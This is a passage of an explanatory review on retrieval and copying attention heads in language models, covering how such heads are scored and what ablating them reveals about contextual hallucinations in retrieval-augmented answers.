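# Retrieval and copying heads in language models, and what ablating them shows about unfaithful answers

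## What is a contextual hallucination, and which parts of a language model handle a source document?

A contextual hallucination is a statement by a language model that contradicts the source text in its prompt or has no support in it. The problem arises often in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search system fetches documents and places them in the prompt for the model to answer from. Researchers have traced much of the model's reading of these documents to a small share of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. When they switch those heads off, the model still writes fluent sentences but often makes up information it would otherwise have taken from the document. It is harder to determine whether the same failure causes errors in an unmodified model.

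*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of model answers that people checked against their sources, includes an example in which the question is how to prepare for an ultrasound. One retrieved passage recommends having a 3D ultrasound between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer recommends weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures", which is the wrong range, although the correct one was only a few words away in the prompt.

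### Faithful and true

An answer is faithful if the source supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, pulled the two apart on purpose. They took the question of whom the United States fought in the First World War, with a passage naming Germany, and then changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the passage. With an invented answer (say, Spain) added, the example fills all four boxes:

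| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Passage names Germany, answer is Germany | Passage names Taiwan, answer is Taiwan |
| **Unfaithful** | Passage names Taiwan, answer is Germany | Passage names Germany, answer is Spain |

The model in their example answered "Germany" both times. The second "Germany" is a contextual hallucination even though it is true.

Some researchers define contextual hallucination more narrowly, in a way that excludes the Taiwan example. In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) use the term only when the prompt contains the correct facts and the output still gets them wrong. They distinguish this from closed-book hallucination, where the model has no source and answers from parametric knowledge (what it learned in training). Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, also study only cases where the retrieved text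 is accurate and relevant. The difference affects how to read the evidence, because experiments often use altered passages, and many users would want a model to keep answering "Germany" when given one.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, applied the distinction between faithful and factual to one-sentence news summaries. One system's summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, but the article never gave the year. They call such additions extrinsic hallucinations, even when they are true. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material that is in the source, as when another system called the candidate Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". Their annotators found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false.

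The ultrasound answer is an intrinsic error. The numbers 20 and 32 came from the passage, so a component that copies text from the source may have worked correctly even though the answer was wrong. An explanation of unfaithful answers based only on failed copying will miss cases like this one.

Researchers also disagree about whether a true but unsupported addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they are correct and improve the summary. Niu and colleagues mark them as hallucinations, arguing that models often get detailed facts wrong and that RAG applications usually tell the model to stay within its references. They also give these cases an "implicit truth" tag, so that anyone who disagrees can filter them out.

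### How a transformer moves text around

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B, a Meta model that many of the experiments use, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads.

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, and it does no processing of its own. Each component reads from it, computes something and adds the result back, where it stays unless a later component removes it.

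Attention heads work across positions. At position *i*, a head gives every position *j* up to and including *i* an attention weight, and the weights sum to one. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the head then adds this to the residual stream at *i*:

$$\text{Attn}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

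Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j* as it enters the layer, $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight, and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix fixed by training. The output is a weighted average of earlier positions, each transformed by $W_{OV}$. The head computes the weights using a second fixed matrix, $W_{QK}$. It calculates $x_i W_{QK} x_j^{\top}$ for each *j* and divides by a constant. It then applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one.

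An attention head has two parts, which Elhage and colleagues stress are separable. The QK circuit determines where the head reads, and the OV circuit determines what it writes. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) point out in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* that two heads with identical attention patterns can write entirely different things. Attention weights therefore show where a head read, but not what it contributed to the answer.

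Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. Each layer multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A common analogy is a lookup table, in which each column of the first matrix detects a pattern and the corresponding row of the second is a vector that the layer adds in proportion to how strongly the pattern matched. One column might respond to text about Paris, and its corresponding row might be a vector that favours "France".

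After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and another softmax converts them into probabilities for the next token. Since the residual stream is a sum, the logits are a sum as well (ignoring a normalisation step):

$$\text{logits} = \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{Attn}\, W_U + \sum_{\text{layers}} \text{FFN}\, W_U + x W_U$$

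where $x$ is the original token vector. This lets a researcher work out how much each head directly raised the score of "Taiwan". It does not capture what a head contributes indirectly, by changing the input of later layers.

The logit lens applies the same last step after a middle layer *l*. It computes $\text{LayerNorm}(x^l)\,W_U$ from the residual stream $x^l$, as if the model ended there. Comparing the results just before and after a feed-forward layer estimates how far that layer moved the prediction. The method assumes that middle layers already write in the format the last layer uses, which is more plausible for later layers than for earlier ones.

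### The simplest copying circuit

Suppose a text has mentioned Dolores Park, and the model has just written "Dolores" again. An induction head makes "Park" the likely next token. First, at the position of "Park", a head in an early layer attends to the previous token and records in the residual stream that it was "Dolores". At the new "Dolores", the induction head's QK circuit compares the current token with the records at earlier positions, and the head attends to "Park". Its OV circuit then raises the logit of the token it attends to.

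The general pattern is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. Elhage and colleagues found these heads only in models with at least two attention layers, as expected if the second head depends on the record left by the first. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) analyses the circuit in six masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right. The match between neighbouring-token records added between 2.7 and 8.3 to the attention score before the softmax, and no other term reached 2.4.

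This circuit doesn't depend on facts about San Francisco and would copy a nonsense name equally well. But it can only continue a phrase whose beginning is already in the text. To answer a question from a document, a model has to use the question to find the right phrase, which takes more than an induction head. Induction heads share the last of the three steps with a wider class, copying heads, whose OV circuits raise the logits of whatever tokens they attend to. Researchers can score heads for this property from the weights alone.

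### Heads move, feed-forward layers store

Roughly, then, attention heads move information and feed-forward layers store it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, adopt a version of this view, as do Sun and colleagues. If it is right, an answer might be unfaithful because heads bring too little from the document, because feed-forward layers add too much from memory, or both.

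The claim that heads move information follows from the architecture. No other component connects one position with another, so anything an answer takes from a document has to pass through some head. The claim that feed-forward layers hold the knowledge is empirical, and it is incomplete. Elhage and colleagues studied small models with no feed-forward layers, and even the one-layer versions had learned which words tend to follow which, partly in the weights of the heads. A head can therefore contribute information learned in training. A feed-forward layer at the answer position also works on whatever the heads have brought there, including information from the document. The division of labour is best treated as a hypothesis, and the experiments test how far it holds.

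### Ways of switching a head off

A head may be active whenever the model answers correctly without helping to produce the answer. To test whether it helps, researchers ablate the head, meaning they remove or neutralise its contribution while the model runs, and see what changes. Different ablation methods remove different things.

The bluntest way to ablate a head is to set its output to zero. This removes everything the head adds, including any constant part that later layers rely on. A gentler method replaces the output with the head's average output, which keeps the constant part and discards what was specific to this prompt. Gema and colleagues average only the query, the vector that the QK circuit compares with earlier positions. The head still reads from earlier positions and writes an output, but what it searches for no longer depends on the question. Sun and colleagues instead replace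 the attention scores with random draws from a normal distribution, then apply the softmax. Over a long document, no position then stands out by much, so the head writes something close to a blend of the whole text.

Removing any fifty heads might damage a model, so experimenters also remove fifty randomly chosen heads. Only the difference between the two results is evidence about the heads being studied. Ablation can also produce inputs to later layers that are unlike any in training, and the resulting errors may then be due more to the unusual input than to the loss of the head's function.

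Ferrando and colleagues raise the second worry specifically about zeroing and noise, and Gema and colleagues chose averages because of it. Ferrando and colleagues also describe self-repair, in which later components make up for a missing one. Because of self-repair, an ablation can understate a head's importance as well as exaggerate it.

The random control also has a weakness. Models often perform almost as well when they lose a sizeable fraction of their heads, so a random set may consist mostly of heads that do little for any task. Sun and colleagues tighten the comparison by pairing each of 32 copying heads with the nearest other head in the same layer. Even this comparison does not show that the copying heads serve reading in particular unless the ablated model also keeps its performance on questions that need no document.

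### Four recurring tests

In the needle test, a short sentence containing the answer to a question (the needle) is hidden in a long, irrelevant text (the haystack), and the model has to answer the question. In one needle used by Wu and colleagues, the top recommendation for a visitor to San Francisco is a sandwich in Dolores Park. They ran about 600 trials per model, with three needles, haystacks of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten insertion depths. They also checked by hand that the model could not answer from memory, so a correct answer had to come from the text. But the task is artificial, because the needle has nothing to do with the surrounding text and the model only has to repeat it.

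RAGTruth is much closer to ordinary use. Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 prompts to six models and collected 17,790 answers, made up of replies to everyday questions, descriptions of businesses from structured data, and news summaries. Two annotators marked the unsupported words in each answer. They agreed on 91.8% of whole answers but only 78.8% of marked passages, which suggests that it is hard to decide exactly where a hallucination starts and ends. Overall, 43.1% of the answers contained at least one hallucination, ranging from about 14% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 66% for Mistral-7B. Baseless additions were more common than contradictions. The models date from 2023, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones. The collection is still a standard test, and *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses it. *LUMINA*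 (2025) gives the usual split as 15,090 answers for training detectors and 2,700 for testing them, and adds a later set of annotated answers from Llama-3-8B.

NQ-Swap applies the substitution from the Taiwan example on a large scale. Longpre and colleagues took questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with Wikipedia passages, and replaced the answer throughout each passage with another name of the same type. They measured how often a model gave the original answer ($p_o$) and how often it gave the substitute ($p_s$), and defined the memorisation ratio as $p_o/(p_o+p_s)$. The model they trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. It gave the original in up to 20% of cases and some third answer in the rest, so swapped passages seem to cause other errors as well as answers from memory. This may be partly because the edited passages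 read less naturally. People judged 84% of the substitutions fluent, against 98% of the originals, and *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) cites later work suggesting that large models resist swapped passages because the text is no longer coherent. It also cites a study in which models with a good retriever relied almost entirely on the retrieved evidence.

XSum, the dataset behind the mayoral election summaries, pairs each of 226,711 BBC articles with the introductory sentence a journalist wrote for it, which serves as the summary. That sentence often contains true details that are missing from the rest of the article, so a system trained on these pairs learns to add details that aren't in its source. Models that never trained on XSum also add details. In an example from Chuang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat included a figure of $100m in its summary of an article that didn't mention that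 amount.

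## How are retrieval heads found, and what happens when they are masked?

Wu and colleagues find retrieval heads by recording where every head attends while a model answers needle tests. They score each head by how often its strongest attention falls on the word the model is about to copy from the needle. They then mask the highest-scoring heads and give the model a new set of needle tests.

### Scoring a head

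Suppose that a needle consists of ten tokens, "go eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on sunny days". The model has read the haystack and the question, has written "go eat a sandwich in", and is about to write "Dolores". For each head, Wu and colleagues find the position with the largest attention weight at this step. The head has copied the token if two conditions hold:

- The token that the model writes next belongs to the needle.
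- The position with the largest weight lies inside the needle and holds that same token.

A head that attends most to the needle's "Dolores" gets credit. A head that attends most to "Park", or to another "Dolores" elsewhere in the haystack, gets none. The check runs again for every token that the model writes. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head *h* copied, the head's score for the trial is

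$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine of the ten tokens scores 0.9, and one that copies only "Dolores" and "Park" scores 0.2. Wu and colleagues average each head's score over roughly 600 needle tests and count it as a retrieval head if the average is above 0.1. The averages stabilize after a few trials, and in Mistral-7B, raising the number of needles from ten to 100 did not change which heads qualified.

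The score counts only exact copying, so it can miss heads that help a model restate the needle in other words. It also doesn't measure what a head writes, so only an experiment such as masking can show whether a high-scoring head helps produce the answer.

A high score also does not distinguish heads that find the needle from heads that continue copying it. The model needs the question only to locate the start of the needle. Once it has written "go eat a sandwich in", an induction head can find "Dolores" by continuing the phrase.

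### How many heads pass

Wu and colleagues tested models from four families, with 6 to 34 billion parameters in the standard designs. Between 45% and 73% of the heads scored exactly zero, and another 25% to 52% scored above zero but below the threshold. About 3% to 6% passed the threshold, and 0.1% to 0.8% scored above 0.5. A model with 1,024 heads would have some 30 to 60 retrieval heads, of which one to eight would copy more than half of the needle on average.

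In *DeCoRe*, Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) scored the heads in five later models and found the same steep decline. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the top head scored 0.94, the tenth 0.44, the thirtieth 0.14 and the fiftieth 0.09. The fiftieth head also fell just short of the threshold in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 5,120 heads, so less than 1% of that model's heads are retrieval heads. The share of roughly 5% that Wu and colleagues found at every size may therefore not hold for larger models.

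A head can get an average score of 0.1 by copying a tenth of the needle's tokens on every trial, or by copying the whole needle on one trial in ten. To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues also measure activation frequency, the share of trials in which a head copies at least one token. Twelve heads in Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama-2-7B with extra training on long texts, and 36 heads in Yi-6B-200K had an activation frequency of 1. Wu and colleagues call these heads always active, though they may copy only one token per trial. Other heads responded only to certain phrases, such as the one about the sandwich or the one about the park.

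The set of active heads also varies with the task. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) compared retrieval scores between tasks. Scores on a real task mostly resembled those on an artificial version of the same task, with cosine similarities above 0.66 (1 would mean identical profiles). The resemblance was much weaker between question answering and tasks that required finding insights or citing documents for a summary. A needle test may therefore identify the heads that matter for short factual questions but miss some that matter for summaries.

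### Do fine-tuned models inherit the heads?

Models mostly keep the same retrieval heads after further training. Wu and colleagues found that head scores correlated at 0.84 between Llama-2-7B and its long-context version, 0.87 between Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version, and 0.91 between Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model that appears to derive from Mistral's weights. The original Llama-2-7B already has these heads with a context window of only about 4,000 tokens, so training on long texts did not create them.

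No correlation between models from different families exceeded 0.05. This is only weak evidence that the families work differently, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 19 in layer 16 of one model has no natural counterpart in a separately trained model, so two models with identical mechanisms could still show almost no correlation.

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, found similar inheritance with a different measure. They gave a model a context, a question and an answer that was either truthful or hallucinated. For each head, they trained a linear classifier to predict whether the answer was truthful or hallucinated from the head's output at the last answer token. The classifier's accuracy is the head's Truth Score. These scores correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98 between base models and versions adapted to handle images.

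The correlations were lower when Choi and colleagues used different datasets for the base model and its descendants. Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama 2, still correlated at 0.51 to 0.64 with its image-reading descendants, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 with the unrelated Mistral-7B. This may be because Vicuna's attention weights differed from its descendants' by about 0.03 on average, and from Mistral's by about 1.01. But a Truth Score only shows that a head's output contains information about whether an answer fits the context. A head could have a high score without copying anything, so the result supports the idea of inheritance but is not a new measurement of retrieval heads.

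The heads form during pretraining, possibly quite suddenly. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, counted them in 45 training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. The count stayed near 100 until the model had trained on about two trillion tokens, then rose about 3.5-fold, to between 300 and 449. This was a single training run. Bayram's main analysis finds only 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B, so the timing of the rise is more reliable than its size.

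### Masking the heads in needle tests

Wu and colleagues masked heads from the highest-scoring down and compared the results with those from masking the same number of random heads. They tested the models on needles that had not been used to score the heads. Llama-2-7B-80K scored 63.6 on the needle test with 20 retrieval heads masked, compared with 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. With 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of the total, Llama-2-7B-80K, Mixtral-8x7B and Yi-6B-200K all scored below 50, while masking random heads lowered their scores much less.

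The same contrast appeared in Jamba, which combines attention with layers of a different design, and in models that process images. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, masking 20 heads cut a model's accuracy at locating a described object by up to 80 percentage points, while masking random heads had little effect.

Wu and colleagues sort the wrong answers into three types. In incomplete retrieval, the model gives part of the needle, for example by recommending Dolores Park on a sunny day and leaving out the sandwich. In hallucination, it makes up an answer, such as going to the beach or visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. In wrong extraction, it repeats something irrelevant from the haystack.

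Masking more heads first made retrieval incomplete, typically once the heads that scored above 0.4 were gone. The remaining heads each copied only some of the tokens, so the model received fragments of the needle. As still more heads were masked, the model invented answers more often, until it recovered nothing from the needle.

An invented answer is not surprising at that point, because masking cuts off access to the needle but leaves the question in the prompt and the rest of the model running, and the model must still choose a next token. Without the document, the Golden Gate Bridge is a sensible answer to a question about San Francisco. Wu and colleagues had checked that the models could not produce the needle from memory, but a model can still answer the question with something else from memory.

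### Where the heads look when nothing is masked

Unmodified models also fail some needle tests, and Wu and colleagues examined the retrieval heads in those cases. When the model repeated the wrong part of the haystack, the heads were active but attended to the wrong section. When it gave an incomplete answer, they did not attend to the missing words. When it made something up, they attended mainly to the first token of the input.

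Attention heads in language models often attend to the first token, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no position matches the head's query. Most of it then tends to go to the first token, which gives the head little useful information.

From these cases, Wu and colleagues conclude that the activation of retrieval heads explains whether an answer is factual or hallucinated. Part of that link is true by definition. A head only counts as active if the model writes a token from the needle, so no head can be active while the model writes "Golden Gate Bridge". The attention to the first token is more informative, because the definition does not require it. But it does not show where the failure began, since an earlier component may have given the retrieval heads poor information for locating the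 needle. Wu and colleagues also illustrate the pattern only with single cases, which do not show how often it occurs.

### From needles to documents and reasoning

For a more realistic test, Wu and colleagues took paragraphs from news articles and had GPT-4 write a question and answer for each. The articles were recent enough that the answers should not have been in the model's training data. They tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and scored it by F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference.

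Masking 50 retrieval heads lowered F1 to 47.5, and masking 100 lowered it to 32.3. With random heads masked, or none, F1 stayed between 55.4 and 56.7. Wu and colleagues report the losses as 9.2% and 23.1%, but these are F1 points. The relative losses are about 16% and 42%.

Some examples use passages about invented places, which a model cannot know from training. One passage describes the cliffs of Eldoria, known for their crimson colour at sunset and for the rare Starfire flowers on their edges. The model correctly answered that the cliffs are famous for their colour at sunset when 100 random heads were masked, but with 100 retrieval heads masked, it answered that people harvest the brilliant red flowers on the cliffs for healing potions. The model made up the potions, but the flowers and the cliffs come from the passage, so it could still use some information from the text.

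The examples also show the limits of the claim that masking harms accuracy but not fluency. Asked to paraphrase a sentence about a clear lake, the same masked model wrote about a waterfall that "cascades over a plateau that dangles from the sides" of other plateaus, which is grammatical but makes little sense. The best evidence that masked models can invent content fluently comes from milder masking.

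Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral on three sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought). Masking made little difference when the model answered directly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, it scored between 54.0% and 57.2% in every condition. They infer that the model was answering from parametric knowledge, which is plausible for MMLU. The result for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is much less useful because the unmasked model got only 2.5% of them right without reasoning, so masking could hardly lower its score.

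When it reasoned before answering, the unmasked model solved 45.1% of the GSM8K problems. Masking 50 retrieval heads cut this to 22.1%, and masking 100 cut it to 2.0%. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, which makes 540 metres. The masked model calculated with six sessions of one sprint each and got 360. It left out a condition in the question. This error suggests that the same heads retrieve any earlier text needed for the answer, including instructions and perhaps the model's own working.

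Random heads did considerable damage here too, cutting the GSM8K score to 34.4% and 21.3%. A measure from *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) helps to separate the two effects. It defines the effect of a set of heads as the additional drop,

$$E(S) = \bar{r} - t$$

where *t* is the score after masking the set *S* and $\bar{r}$ is the average score after masking random sets of the same size. On GSM8K the additional drop is 12.3 points for 50 heads and 19.3 points for 100. The total drops were 23.0 and 43.1 points, so roughly half of the loss would have followed from masking other heads.

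The same study draws its random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads, excluding the retrieval heads themselves. Wu and colleagues describe matching only the number of heads. If retrieval heads sit in layers where masking any head badly hurts performance, a control that ignores layers overstates how much retrieval heads in particular matter.

### Llama-3-8B with its retrieval heads masked

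Gema and colleagues masked heads to build a decoding method, but they also report how the masked model performs alone. They set the outputs of up to 100 heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct to zero and tested the model on tasks with and without a source text. For randomly chosen heads, they averaged the results over several draws.

| Task | No masking | 10 retrieval heads | 10 random heads | 100 retrieval heads | 100 random heads |
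|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (altered passage) | 60.6 | 42.9 | 61.4 | 39.0 | 54.7 |
| Natural Questions, with passage | 69.7 | 64.3 | 69.5 | 56.6 | 66.5 |
| XSum, factual consistency | 47.6 | 36.6 | 44.5 | 17.1 | 28.5 |
| XSum, overlap with reference | 19.9 | 20.5 | 20.1 | 19.5 | 17.1 |
| TriviaQA, no passage | 56.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 52.6 | 47.0 |
| Following instructions | 70.2 | 62.7 | 68.6 | 47.5 | 48.9 |

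The clearest results come from masking ten retrieval heads, about 1% of the model's heads. This lowered the model's score by 17.7 points on NQ-Swap, where a correct answer has to come from the altered passage. Masking ten random heads did not lower the score. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model had to answer from memory, masking the retrieval heads lowered the score by only 0.8 points, so the model kept most of its ability to recall facts.

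The score on Natural Questions with the original passages fell by only 5.4 points. One explanation is that the model often remembers the true answer, so it can still be right when it no longer uses the passage. On NQ-Swap the remembered answer counts as wrong, but the score does not show whether the model gave that answer or some third one.

When Gema and colleagues masked retrieval heads, the first ten accounted for most of the drop in the NQ-Swap score. As they masked more, the score moved between about 39 and 47. Even with 100 heads masked, the model gave the substituted answer 39% of the time, so other heads must have copied it from the context in those cases.

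As Gema and colleagues masked more retrieval heads, the factual consistency of summaries fell steadily, from 47.6 to 17.1 on an automatic measure called factKB. Overlap with the reference summary, measured with ROUGE-L, hardly changed, so a summary can evidently keep its usual form and much of its vocabulary while its facts go wrong. However, masking random heads also lowered factual consistency, and the results varied a lot between draws, with a standard deviation of about 9 points for 100 heads and nearly 15 for 50.

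The comparison with random heads is harder to interpret when 100 heads are masked. Masking either set lowered instruction-following scores by more than 20 points, so the model was no longer working normally. On TriviaQA, masking random heads did more harm than masking retrieval heads. This supports the view that retrieval heads matter little for recall from memory, but it also shows that masking 100 random heads is not a harmless baseline.

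Accuracy fell most on questions that need several facts from a text. When the model was given the source passages and reasoned step by step, its accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 69.8% to 59.9% with ten retrieval heads masked and to 23.3% with 100 masked. With 60 retrieval heads masked, accuracy was 41.8%, compared with 63.7% when 60 random heads were masked. Each reasoning step gives the model another chance to misread the passages or its own earlier text.

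### Removing the right thing

These results depend on the masking code removing one head and nothing else, which is easy to get wrong. Most implementations place the outputs of all the heads in a layer side by side in one vector, then multiply it by an output matrix. Each head has its own slice of the vector until that multiplication, so the code must set the slice to zero before then. Afterwards, every slice mixes contributions from all the heads, and zeroing one does not remove a head.

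*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) measured how much the error matters by masking each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, with both methods on a copying task. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, so the faulty method gave almost no information about which heads mattered. Gema and colleagues apply their mask before the output matrix, as does *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*.

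### Newer models and a stricter needle

Bayram repeated the masking experiment with a needle that no model could guess, a passphrase of five random characters hidden in the text of a book. Before masking, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B both found it every time in texts of up to about 4,000 tokens. Masking 87 retrieval heads lowered OLMo-2's accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, and masking 58 lowered Qwen2.5's from 1.00 to 0.58. Masking the same numbers of random heads had no effect in either model.

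The contrast with random heads is sharper than in earlier work, partly because the test counts only exact matches. A model that recovers four of the five characters scores the same as one that recovers none. OLMo-2 scored zero because it never reproduced the whole passphrase, but it may still have read part of it.

Bayram chose the heads with a simpler score than Wu and colleagues used, based on how often a head's strongest attention falls on the needle when the answer begins. He compared it with a score closer to theirs, which measures attention to the needle from the tokens of the answer. The two methods agreed on only 47% of the retrieval heads in OLMo-2 and 22% in Qwen2.5. The simpler score may pick out heads that find the needle but miss those that continue copying it, since there is no phrase to continue when the answer begins.

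The choice of score can change the result. Bayram also ran a partial ablation of rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which most current models use to encode the distance between tokens. RoPE rotates pairs of dimensions in a head's query and key vectors at different speeds, and Bayram set the slowest pairs to zero. When he did this to half of Mistral-7B's retrieval heads as chosen by the simpler score, accuracy fell by about 0.2, but it also fell when he did the same to other heads in those layers. With heads chosen by the copying score, accuracy fell from 1.00 to zero, and zeroing the same pairs in the other heads had no effect.

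A partial ablation can also miss an effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, removing these dimensions from 30% of the retrieval heads lowered accuracy by only 0.045, but removing them from half lowered it by 0.585, and from all of them by 0.975. Retrieval heads seem to compensate for one another, as Wu and colleagues' partial answers also suggest, so finding no change after masking only a few heads does not show that they are unimportant.

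Bayram also checked whether the altered models could still predict ordinary text. In OLMo-2, removing 16 of the 128 dimensions from 30 heads cut accuracy on the needle test to 0.885 and raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.9%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same operation cut accuracy to 0.31 and raised perplexity by 10%. The damage was quite specific to retrieval in OLMo-2 and less so in Qwen2.5-7B.

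### Does one set of heads serve every task?

In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues built eight fact-extraction tasks from companies' annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and ran them on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they ranked the heads, masked the top ones and measured accuracy on all eight tasks.

Within a model, masking the heads for one task usually also harmed performance on the others, which suggests that the tasks share a pool of heads. The comparison of question answering with summary tasks suggested separate subsets. The two findings are compatible because all eight tasks here involve retrieving a fact from the same kind of document.

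The tasks whose heads caused the most damage when masked differed between models. After adjusting for the number of masked heads, the damage from masking a task's heads in one model explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in another. The tasks most impaired by masking were more consistent across models, with 18% to 59% of the variation shared. Some kinds of fact seem harder to extract when retrieval heads are masked, whichever heads a model uses.

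Anand and colleagues also saved the retrieval heads' outputs from the unmodified model and inserted them into the masked model. This recovered between a substantial part and nearly all of the lost log-probability of the correct answer. Inserting outputs from low-ranked heads, random heads or other heads in the same layers did not. The result is stronger evidence than masking alone that retrieval heads carry the answer, because if masking did harm only by giving later layers unusual inputs, restoring any missing output might have helped.

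### Counting records in a long text

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, used a task with up to 20 needles, which were short records that each gave a city and its score. They scattered the records through a set of essays and asked how many there were. Their masking experiments used Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, which can answer at once or write out their reasoning first.

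When the models answered immediately, some heads spread their attention over all the records. Masking 32 of these heads in Qwen changed its answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count, compared with 4.0% for random heads from the same layers. Masking six in Gemma changed its answer by 24.7%, compared with 6.0% for random heads.

When the models reasoned first, they listed the records one at a time, and the relevant heads attended to whichever record came next. Masking these heads raised the failure rate for the next record by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 6.7 for random heads. With the relevant heads masked, the final count failed every time. Masking random heads also raised the final count's failure rate, by 36.7 points in Qwen and 56.7 in Gemma, probably because the masking continued through the whole list and any error along the way makes the total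 wrong. The next record is therefore the better measure of retrieval.

Qwen still named the next record correctly in at least nine of ten cases with 64 heads masked, and dropped to four in ten with 128. When Shan and colleagues masked a few heads, some heads in later layers attended more to the right record. This looks like self-repair, although they did not test whether the extra attention kept the answers correct.

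In two further tasks, the effect of masking heads depended on the model's accuracy beforehand. Models had to report the record at a given position in the text in one task, and count the records in one category in the other. Without reasoning, they were right 13% to 29% of the time before any masking, so their scores had little room to fall, and the difference between masking selected and random heads was small and inconsistent. With reasoning, Qwen always named the next record correctly in the position task before masking. Its accuracy fell to 10.9% when 128 selected heads were masked, but only to 98.1% when 128 random heads were masked.

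## Which heads carry an answer that the document states in other words?

Wu and colleagues' token-matching score credits a head only if its strongest attention falls on the same token that the model writes next. This works when the answer repeats the needle. But people often word their questions about a document differently from the passage that answers them, and a head may then help by reading one phrase and writing another.

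Gema and colleagues illustrate this with a text that connects a character called Yuki to the Eiffel Tower. If the question asks for the landmark, the model can copy "Eiffel Tower". If it asks, say, which character has been to France, the answer is "Yuki", and a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" while its output favours "Yuki". Token matching does not count this as retrieval because the attended token differs from the answer token.

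Earlier layers may already have copied the name "Yuki" into the residual stream at later words in the sentence, such as "Tower". A head that attends to "Tower" could then retrieve the name from that position without inferring anything about France.

### Questions that share no words with the needle

Gema and colleagues use NoLiMa ("no literal matching"), a benchmark that *NOLIMA* (2025) introduced to reduce the overlap in wording between questions and needles. That overlap may make ordinary needle tests too easy. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden, so the test combines reading with parametric knowledge.

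Gema and colleagues write that the answer may share no words with the needle, but in this example the answer, "Yuki", appears in the needle, and only the question is worded differently. NoLiMa is therefore a better test of whether a model can find the right sentence by its meaning than of whether it can restate what the sentence says.

The best head's average token-matching score was 0.97 on ordinary needle tests and 0.03 on NoLiMa. Gema and colleagues attribute the drop to heads attending to one token while the model writes another. Short answers may also lower the score. If the score is divided by the length of the needle, as Wu and colleagues' is, a head that perfectly copies a one-token name from a 12-token needle scores 0.08.

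### Scoring a head by what it writes

Gema and colleagues propose Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), which measures how much a head raises the logit of the correct answer and how much of that increase comes from the needle. They use only trials the model answered correctly, and only the steps when it generated an answer token.

Suppose that the correct token at step *t* is *y*. Since a head's output is a sum over earlier positions, each position *j* makes its own contribution to the answer's logit (again ignoring normalisation):

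$$\phi_{t,j} = a_{t,j}\, x_j W_{OV}\, u_y$$

Here $a_{t,j}$ is the attention weight, $x_j W_{OV}$ is what the head would write if it attended only to position *j*, and $u_y$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for token *y*. In one illustration, a head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki". Another head gives it a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to that logit.

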